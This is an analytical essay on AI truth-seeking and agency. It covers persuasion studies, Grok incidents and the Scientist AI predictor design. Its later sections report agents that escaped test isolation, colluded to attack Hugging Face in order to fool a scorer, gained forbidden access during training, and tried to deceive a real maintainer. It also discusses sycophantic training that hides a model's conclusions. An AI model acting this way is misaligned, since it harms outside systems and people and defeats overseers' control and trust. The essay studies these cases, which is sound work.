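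When evidence is weak, readers' conclusions also depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. If one reader first gives the claim a 20% chance and another gives it 80%, they should be at about 39% and 91% after the ten weak studies. After the three experiments, both should be above 99.9%.

### What a better reasoner could add

However, a study's value as evidence, given above as 1.1, depends partly on what the reader knows about how it was done. This is the best argument that intelligence can still do a great deal. A careful reader might find that seven of the ten studies are worthless and that the other three, which used unusually good comparisons, each favour the claim by 3 to 1. The odds would then be 27 to 1, and the probability would be 96% instead of 72%.

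Such a reader could also correct for selective publication. Suppose a study has a 60% chance of reporting job losses if the increase causes them, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If journals print only studies that report losses, a printed study's conclusion is no evidence, because every printed study has the same conclusion. But if the reader learns from a registry that economists ran 20 studies and journals printed 12, that count is evidence that the increase causes job losses, because we would expect about 12 if it does and only 2 if it doesn't.

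A system that had read every state's laws and payroll records might find natural experiments nobody has noticed, in which something close to chance decided who got a raise. Card and Krueger found one at a state border. There may be others in the dates when cities adjust wages for inflation, or in shopping districts that a city boundary divides.

Gao and Xiao provide some evidence that AI can already judge studies this way. They had agents list the defensible ways to analyse the data behind ten published papers, then had separate agents discard the invalid ones before anyone saw a result. The agents reproduced every paper's original estimates and ran 1,755 variations. Some conclusions held in every valid variation, while others held in none. In five of the ten papers, the authors had called a result robust when their own data did not support that claim. The work cost tens of dollars per paper.

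This improves on ordinary peer review, although the verdicts depend on the agents' judgement of which analyses are valid. So far the method has mostly shown which conclusions deserve less confidence. It can't remove a confounder that every study shares, and it can find only natural experiments that have already happened.

### Predicting the results of social experiments

Social scientists do run experiments on smaller questions, such as whether a message changes people's opinions or a cash grant raises school attendance. Researchers can use these experiments to test whether models know anything about society beyond what people have written about a given study.

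In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate people's answers in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy stayed high for studies not yet published. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often did better than human experts. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments conducted in everyday settings. Their system struggled with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects on which opinions also tend to be strongest. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model may have already read some of the results.

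In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model further training on individual answers from 210 past experiments. On studies it had never seen, its predictions then matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before.

The strictest test came in November 2026. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for numerical forecasts of the results. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after their knowledge cutoff. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's 862 forecasts for 21 papers with a simple baseline that always predicts the average effect found in the other papers. Errors are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. If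 the standard deviation of people's incomes is $20,000, an error of 0.05 is $1,000.

| | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

Five of the six models that Vivalt tested also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time. Among the newer models, the more capable ones were only slightly more accurate. On the same 21 papers, the five best models all had mean squared errors between 0.021 and 0.024, although some of that error comes from random variation in the studies themselves.

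This is good evidence that models track the truth about some social questions. But 37 of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with used randomised designs. She also needed studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast.

The success may not carry over to the minimum wage. A trial that gives money to a few hundred families leaves the rest of the economy much as it was, while a minimum wage affects every employer in a state. The result of a randomised trial is also usually close to the real effect, whereas the result of a study of wage records depends partly on the researchers' choices. A model might predict very accurately what economists will publish about a wage increase because it has learned their habits. A published forecast could also change what employers do, which would make the forecast harder to score.

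### How training can hide an answer

A system could work out the answer to a contested question and still not give it. Suppose a model has concluded that a proposed wage increase will probably reduce working hours. Of 100 people who rate its answers, 45 believe that such increases destroy jobs, 45 believe that they don't, and 10 have no opinion. If raters who hold a view approve of a definite answer only when they agree with it, at most 55 people will approve of either definite answer. An answer that says economists disagree might please 70. Training on these ratings would then make the model more likely to give the balanced answer, whatever it has concluded.

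A second model that had worked out nothing would learn to give the same answer. No checker can tell the two models apart, as one could in mathematics, and current lie detectors can't do so reliably. A sycophantic model may also adjust the balance to suit the user.

Nobody has shown that current models are hiding knowledge about the minimum wage. But they could be, so a vague answer to a contested question is weak evidence of ignorance, just as a confident answer is weak evidence of knowledge.

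Measurements show that training leaves models with noticeable political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play roles in 20 scenarios and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average was not statistically different from zero.

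These scores don't show which models are more accurate. The designers of a scale decide where its midpoint lies, and on a factual question the evidence may favour a claim popular mainly with one party. A model that scores zero might be wrong on every question, with errors that favour each side equally. Forecasts of unpublished trials would allow a better test, because researchers could check whether a model's errors tend to favour one side.

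### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

When people can't check an answer, they may judge it by how convincing it sounds, and AI models have become very convincing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed people's views more than standard campaign advertisements did, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, including elite debaters, on all ten policy issues tested, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to the amount of text a person could produce did.

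More persuasive models can be less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive and different prompts up to 27%, mainly by getting them to use more information. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate, because a model rewarded for changing minds gets no reward for being right. That reason still applies, though the exact figures may have changed since the study, which used models from 2025 or earlier.

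A convincing argument is weak evidence when it comes from a model that can argue almost as well for false claims as for true ones. Suppose the model can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 85% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing a convincing case then favours the claim by only 1.06 to 1, which raises a probability of 50% to about 51%. The argument would be better evidence if the model were unlikely to produce a convincing case for the opposite claim.

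### "Truth-seeking" at xAI and in a US order

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has said that he wants its AI to seek the truth as far as possible, even when the result is unpopular. Its chatbot, Grok, fell far short of this in several incidents in 2025. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok praised Hitler. The company apologised and said that faulty code had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

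That same month, the programmer Simon Willison and others found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI then changed Grok's instructions to stop this. In each case Grok's answers depended on its prompt, its users or its owner, although the facts had not changed. Those versions therefore failed the truth-tracking test on these subjects, whatever the company intended. xAI has since replaced them, so the incidents are only weak evidence about Grok today.

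President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

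Most researchers could accept the instruction to admit uncertainty, and it suits the debate over the minimum wage well. But someone still has to decide which information is reliable. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with ideological distortion. These terms have political meanings, but they also raise factual questions, such as whether referees treat dark-skinned players differently. A developer who wants to sell to the government could find it safer to have a model avoid such questions, whatever the evidence shows. Evans and colleagues saw this danger in letting political institutions set standards of truth.

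### Truth-seeking as a social process

Some people think it is a mistake to ask for a truth-seeking machine at all. Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* argues, following the philosopher John Stuart Mill, that people correct their errors through experience and discussion, and that we are each bad at spotting our own mistakes. The essay contrasts systems whose answers nobody can question with systems that bring disagreements into the open. Its example of the second kind is Community Notes on the social network X, where a correction appears under a post if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. The essay admits that notes can appear late, or never if people don't agree.

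The argument is more convincing for contested questions than for checkable ones. People can find out whether Lean accepts a proof without a public debate. In research on the minimum wage, critics have repeatedly exposed assumptions that the original researchers missed, and a system that gave one final answer might discourage such criticism. But discussion, like intelligence, is limited by the available evidence. Cosmos Institute expects false beliefs to collapse eventually as new evidence and arguments accumulate, though on some social questions the decisive evidence may never arrive.

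Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes ways for AI to help people judge evidence. It argues that people usually get clearer feedback, and less interference from politics, when building technology than when trying to understand the world. Developers might therefore make AI good at engineering long before they make it good at policy. One proposal is to run experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. Another is for independent evaluators to check whether a model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, and whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with the model.

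Researchers who studied AI analysts suggest more specific tools. Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI analysis to disclose the prompts and report the results of many reasonable analyses. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among those that other reasonable analyses would have given. A low m-value is a sign that someone may have picked the result from many. When they applied it to the immigration study done by human analysts, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5% of possibilities. LawZero's Scientist AI, a design covered later, would instead treat what people say as evidence to explain, not as fact.

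Forethought also suggests that groups with different political loyalties could train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the systems agree. If a system trained by trade unions and another trained by employers both concluded that a wage increase would eliminate few jobs, each side would have more reason to believe it. The agreement would be much weaker evidence if both groups had trained their systems on the same text, as developers of large models mostly do today.

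## 2025 and 2026: what trained agents have done

By 2026, AI agents could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day, and some had broken into other organisations' computers without being asked to. The agency claim predicts behaviour like this, but the behaviour doesn't show that ability caused it, because capable agents differ from weaker systems in several ways at once.

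Suppose an agent spends six hours on a faulty program, tries a dozen fixes and stops only when the tests pass. Pretraining may explain its persistence, since the training text describes many programmers who kept trying. Outcome-based reinforcement learning may have strengthened whatever behaviour ended in a passing test. The scaffold also saved the agent's notes and prompted it again after each failure, and its instructions were to make the tests pass. These four possible causes are usually present together, so to find out which of them matters, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

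### How long a task agents can complete

The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β is 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

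METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

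The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and success half the time isn't enough for most jobs. Programs score most of the tasks, so the figures may not apply to work that is harder to judge. More importantly for the agency claim, METR gives the agent its goal in every task. A long horizon shows that an agent can keep to a goal someone gives it, but not that it has any goals of its own. Developers also changed all four causes between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, so the trend can't show which lengthened the horizon.

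### Measuring effort separately from ability

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try very hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by testing how fully models use the abilities they have.

They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a set of simulated blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. A model could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%, so a careful model would measure every block several times. The researchers also asked each model to do nothing but estimate a block's height. From its errors on that job, they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. Goal-directedness is then

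$$GD=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability}-\text{random result}}$$

Suppose randomly chosen towers average 15 cm, and a model that made full use of its measuring ability would average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. Because the score is relative to each model's own ability, a less skilled model can score 1, and a more skilled model scores lower if it doesn't make full use of its skill.

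No model was fully goal-directed on every task. All of them measured less often when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait. The researchers tested one model further and found that telling it to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full ability.

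This is evidence against the view that a model's goal pursuit automatically matches its ability. The evidence is limited because the models date from early 2025 or before, and the experiment measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained some of these models to finish quickly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so a model that stopped measuring early may have been following another goal from its training.

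*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's abilities before changing its environment, in order to separate inability from lack of effort. The agent pursued its goal quite robustly. It coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required reaching one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant cues that resembled a goal could still distract it.

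### The same model with a better memory

An agent that forgets its plan may look as if it isn't pursuing anything. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to explore each one, work out how to win and plan its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model with two scaffolds. The standard one keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, which uses features designed by OpenAI, also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories.

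| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the better memory and no extra reasoning than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. Different scaffolds can also distort comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different scaffolds.

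GPT-5.6 Sol also improved with better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The original scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its own settings work best, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

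Both models inferred the aim of each game from the results of their actions, and the added memory let them keep pursuing it without telling them how to win. A poor scaffold can therefore hide a model's capacity to pursue goals, so failure with one scaffold is weak evidence that the model lacks that capacity. These games have fixed rules and definite endings, so doing well at them doesn't show that a model would adopt a goal outside them.

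### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them got around these restrictions and exchanged messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

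Wijk and colleagues found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", so that the agents could fool it. Stealing the answers seems a less likely motive, because within hours of making contact the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

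OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They pursued their aim for days with great skill while acting on a false belief about what would achieve it. They needed accurate knowledge of the computers they broke into, but their success didn't teach them how OpenAI would score them.

### Where the agents' goals came from

OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test and told them that only the specified weakness counted. The agents inferred a further goal of satisfying a stricter scorer. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but did it anyway.

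The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by one of the investigators, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A commenter on the essay suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That could explain why they shared information, since each agent might get something useful in return, but not why some gave up their own chance of success.

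Agents also took on goals from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned it should not harm outside systems, then continued after another agent posted its approval. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Goals acquired this way were new to the agents, but OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool and thinks this training led them to cooperate without that tool.

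OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that training had also rewarded agents for ignoring limits. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to give a post a particular time, which its tools could not do, so it took control of more of the computer and earned its reward that way. Over part of a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it trained this model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration".

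The tasks then gave the agents an unusual opportunity to act on these habits. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussions. If OpenAI had used only solvable tasks and stopped the agents sooner, the same model might have seemed much better behaved.

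The scaffold and instructions mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task can fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model runs with the scaffold and instructions that customers get. Since changing these doesn't alter the model's pretraining or later training, the result is good evidence that ability and training don't produce this behaviour in every setting. OpenAI changed the scaffold and instructions together, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

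The account of training comes from OpenAI's investigation of itself. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to look into how the behaviour arose. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

### AISI's tests and an unreleased model

Later that month, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents had targeted real people and organisations during its own security tests. It had run 122 attempts with seven models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run with some safeguards switched off. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

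According to Scientific American, AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer software maintainer to accept its code. AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. AISI had told the agents to solve a security challenge, but the agents chose to involve outsiders.

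The other five models took no such actions, so asking a model to solve a security challenge with internet access was not enough to cause them. Mythos 5 may have gone further because it was more capable, because Anthropic had trained it differently, or both.

In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope. An agent can exceed its permissions to do exactly what a user asked, so this doesn't show that the model had acquired a new goal. To tell whether it had, outsiders would need to know which tasks it was doing and what its training had rewarded.

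The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents show that such behaviour isn't unique to one company, but the count doesn't measure how common it is, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

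### Capable systems without goals

Some of the most capable AI systems show no sign of pursuing goals. In 2023 Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The same company's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods do. Each model learned by comparing its predictions with existing data, so it could not improve its score by changing the weather or the protein.

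These systems show that not every hard problem requires a goal-directed system. They are weaker evidence about tasks like running a laboratory. A ten-day forecast covers a long period, but GraphCast receives its data at the start and never has to recover from a broken instrument or choose its next observation.

Language models with only pretraining are a closer comparison, because their knowledge is much broader. Such a model may have the knowledge to repair a program or plan an experiment, but when nobody gives it a task, it continues the text it receives. Broad knowledge is therefore not enough to produce an agent. However, these models are also unreliable at long tasks, so they don't show whether a system could become good at such tasks without pursuing goals.

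Soares defines wanting by behaviour, which rules out such a system, so it is more useful to ask whether the same ability requires goals that last beyond the task or override the limits people set.

### Was agency trained in?

These agents may pursue goals because developers trained them to. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting results by forbidden means, and the company had deliberately made the internal model persistent. GraphCast and AlphaFold 2, whose developers rewarded only accurate predictions, show nothing similar. If so, a developer who rewarded different behaviour could get an equally capable system that was less inclined to pursue goals. Market pressure might still discourage developers from trying.

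The other reading is that an AI can't be generally good at hard tasks without this kind of agency. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle won't solve a difficult problem, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed the same persistence that developers want in a programmer. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent should sometimes find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise. GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 don't count against this reading, because neither does such tasks.

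The evidence supports the first reading more strongly on whether agents disregard limits than on whether they pursue goals at all. Some agents refused to join the attack, and changing the scaffold and instructions greatly reduced attempts to break into other systems. But an agent that stays within its limits may still work persistently towards the goal it was given. None of these cases has a system that does long, varied tasks well without pursuing even the goals people give it.

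OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely, which may provide more evidence. If models trained this way solve as many hard tasks as before, their ability did not depend on a tendency to cross limits. If they also start giving up on problems they could have solved, the ability and the tendency may be harder to separate. The company announced these changes a month before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so if that model had received the new training, it wasn't enough to keep the model within its limits.

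### A comparison that could separate the readings

A better test would start with two copies of the same pretrained model. Developers would train one on the final results of long tasks and the other on ratings of each step by people who don't know whether the task later succeeded. Training would continue until both copies could complete, say, 60% of a new set of day-long tasks with the same scaffold and instructions.

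Researchers would then give both copies impossible tasks and chances to exceed their permissions. They would also change the request halfway through other tasks, as in Christiano's test of whether a model's goals come from its user. Suppose the copy trained on results exceeded its permissions in 8% of runs and often kept working on the old request, while the other copy exceeded its permissions in 1% of runs and switched to the new request at once. Since the two copies would be equally capable, the difference would have to come from training.

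If both copies behaved alike, that would support the view that the ability itself leads to such behaviour, although the ratings might also have rewarded persistence. If the second copy never reached 60%, the result would be harder to interpret, because long tasks might require training on results or the developers might just have chosen a poor alternative.

A cheaper test would compare versions of one model saved at different points in its training. OpenAI has already found that probing outside the task increased during a training run. If researchers also measured ability in the same versions, they might find that a model can become more capable without probing more. If both rose together, that would not show that one caused the other.

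Outsiders can't yet run either test on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal model during their investigation, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

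## 2025 and 2026: designing a capable predictor that has no goals

If AI agents get their goals from training, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests, a developer might build a capable system without goals by training it differently. The most developed attempt is the Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal. The programme also aims to make the system's answers independent of what people say, so it is relevant to both the truth claim and the agency claim.

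### From the 2025 proposal to a formal design

Bengio and colleagues set out the plan in 2025 without equations. A world model would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use the system to speed up their research, and developers could use it to check the actions that an untrusted agent proposes. Bengio's group expected more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate, because its training has a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it.

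In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described a version in which a generator suggests explanations and a neutral estimator estimates how probable they are. The generator can be inventive or even misleading, because its suggestions have no effect until the estimator approves them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe, though the guarantees apply only to the estimator, which the paper calls the Predictor. It calls the generator the Explainer, and a scaffold around the two selects which answers to release.

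### Recording who said what

The first step is to rewrite the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. In one example from the formal paper, the record is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true even though the claim is false.

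Suppose a flood of flat-Earth text, like the one that misled an ordinary language model in the earlier example, raises the share of web pages calling the Earth flat from 1% to 99%. When asked what the next page will say, the Scientist AI should change its answer too. But when asked whether the Earth is flat, it has to consider why the pages appeared. A propaganda campaign would produce the same pages whatever shape the Earth is, so by Bayes' rule the pages are almost no evidence of its shape.

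Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting step must achieve but don't provide an algorithm that does it. Mistakes in this step could be hard to undo, because Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 to anything treated as observed. If the program recorded a false measurement as a fact, no later evidence could lower its probability. Recording that a thermometer showed minus 40 degrees would be safer than recording that the metal was at minus 40. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking suspicious observations and, by default, treating statements from most sources only as claims. This default prevents some errors but leaves the Predictor with fewer facts to learn from.

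### Truth as a hidden cause

Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible reasons the source made it. Other reasons might be that the source wanted to sell something or had copied someone else. The Predictor can't observe whether the claim is true, so it has to infer this from how well each reason explains the records.

Suppose a supplier says that an alloy is safe at minus 40 degrees, while an independent laboratory says that it cracks. The supplier would call the alloy safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it cracked. The laboratory would report cracking 90% of the time if the alloy cracked and 5% of the time if it didn't. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the alloy cracks are now

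$$\frac{0.90}{0.95}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}\approx 17$$

to 1, a probability of about 94%. Nine more copies of the supplier's brochure wouldn't change this, although a majority vote would then favour the supplier by ten to one.

For the calculation, the Predictor must know how reliable each source is. It can compare alloy suppliers' past claims with test results. It has far fewer decisive results for judging economists' claims about the minimum wage, so it would be less able to correct for their mistakes.

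Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually provide the simplest explanation of what people say. If a chemical is toxic, that one fact helps explain a research paper, a warning label and a hospital report in another language. But expert consensus could explain many of the same records. A variable that meant "most experts believe this" could be mistaken for truth, like Alice's opinions in the experiments by Farquhar's team. It would stay consistent across translations and paraphrases, and could be distinguished from truth only in cases where the experts were wrong and someone had measured the answer.

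Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit the whole body of evidence less well, so training would penalise it. They present this as an assumption to test. In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest. He named the risk of the hidden variables drifting in meaning. He had arguments that they shouldn't, but couldn't completely rule it out.

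### Training towards the posterior

The target of training is the posterior probability of every statement y in every context x:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

D_n is the set of n rewritten data records. P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world and should favour models with short descriptions. Training minimises a loss that is zero only if the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every question.

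Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so training approximates it by removing inconsistencies between the Predictor's beliefs and the data. The Predictor can answer a question immediately. For a harder question, the Explainer can generate several sets of intermediate statements, such as proof sketches, and the Predictor can evaluate each set and average the results.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates the posterior and its answers are not influenced by any preference about their effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data is poor or its prior is misleading. They prove that overconfident answers become rare with enough training. For example, an answer is overconfident if the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% to a claim whose exact posterior probability is below 90%. But the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor close to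 the posterior on the questions people ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption.

Even then, the Predictor might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. Bengio therefore doesn't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He thinks trustworthy confident answers are enough for safety, because people can refuse any action the Predictor doesn't confidently judge safe.

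### No reward for consequences

The Predictor's training must never reward, penalise or select it because of what its answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It excludes both training on users' approval and choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out. The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences, such as how a hospital's plan will affect its waiting list. Developers may add later events to the data for a new Predictor but can't use them to adjust the current one.

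The formal definition relies on symmetries between possible futures. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. For any published forecast between 25% and 75%, the chance that the marker moves right equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A forecaster with the goal of getting the marker to +10 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

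A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because it must treat left and right as mirror images. If it announces 75% at −5, it must announce 25% at +5, so it can't push the marker towards +10 from both sides. It could still push the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many real situations contain such symmetries, but Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this.

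Developers may find the rule harder to follow across successive products than within a single training run. A company that abandoned every Predictor whose answers displeased its customers would be selecting for the consequences of a Predictor's answers, even if it followed the rule in each training run.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

The marker is a simple case of performative prediction, in which publishing a forecast changes the thing forecast. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if its depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They stay calm if the published forecast gives the bank a 25% chance or less of failing, and rush to withdraw if it is higher. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would each be accurate if published, and no other forecast would. A forecaster that chooses between them decides whether there is a run on the bank.

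Both forecasts satisfy the consistency condition in the formal paper,

$$q=Q(\text{failure}\mid \text{publish } q)$$

where Q is the Predictor's probability and q is the published forecast.

Training on real outcomes could give the forecaster a reason to prefer one outcome over another. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the 5% forecast has an expected score of 0.0475 and the 90% forecast has one of 0.09, so the forecaster does better by keeping depositors calm. But if a run would make failure 99% likely, a 99% forecast would have an expected score of 0.0099, and the forecaster would do better by starting the run, even if it had no separate goal of making banks fail.

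### Counterfactual questions

The 2025 proposal is to ask the AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. Publishing the answer has no effect in that world, so the AI can't make its answer come true that way.

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the answer may be useless in the real world. Once someone has read it, the assumption that nobody would read it is false. Suppose the bank would have a 30% chance of failing if nobody published a forecast. The correct answer to the counterfactual question is 30%, but publishing it would cause a run and raise the chance to 90%.

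Fornasiere and colleagues propose a different counterfactual question: how probable would the event be if the system gave the answer q? The developer asks this for many values of q. In the bank example, the Predictor would report a 5% chance of failure for every forecast up to 25% and a 90% chance for every higher forecast, without choosing between the two possibilities.

Getting accurate answers to these questions is still an open problem, because only the forecast someone publishes has an outcome to check. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the Predictor on small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the result. It is uncertain whether the Predictor could extend what it learned from them to a bank run.

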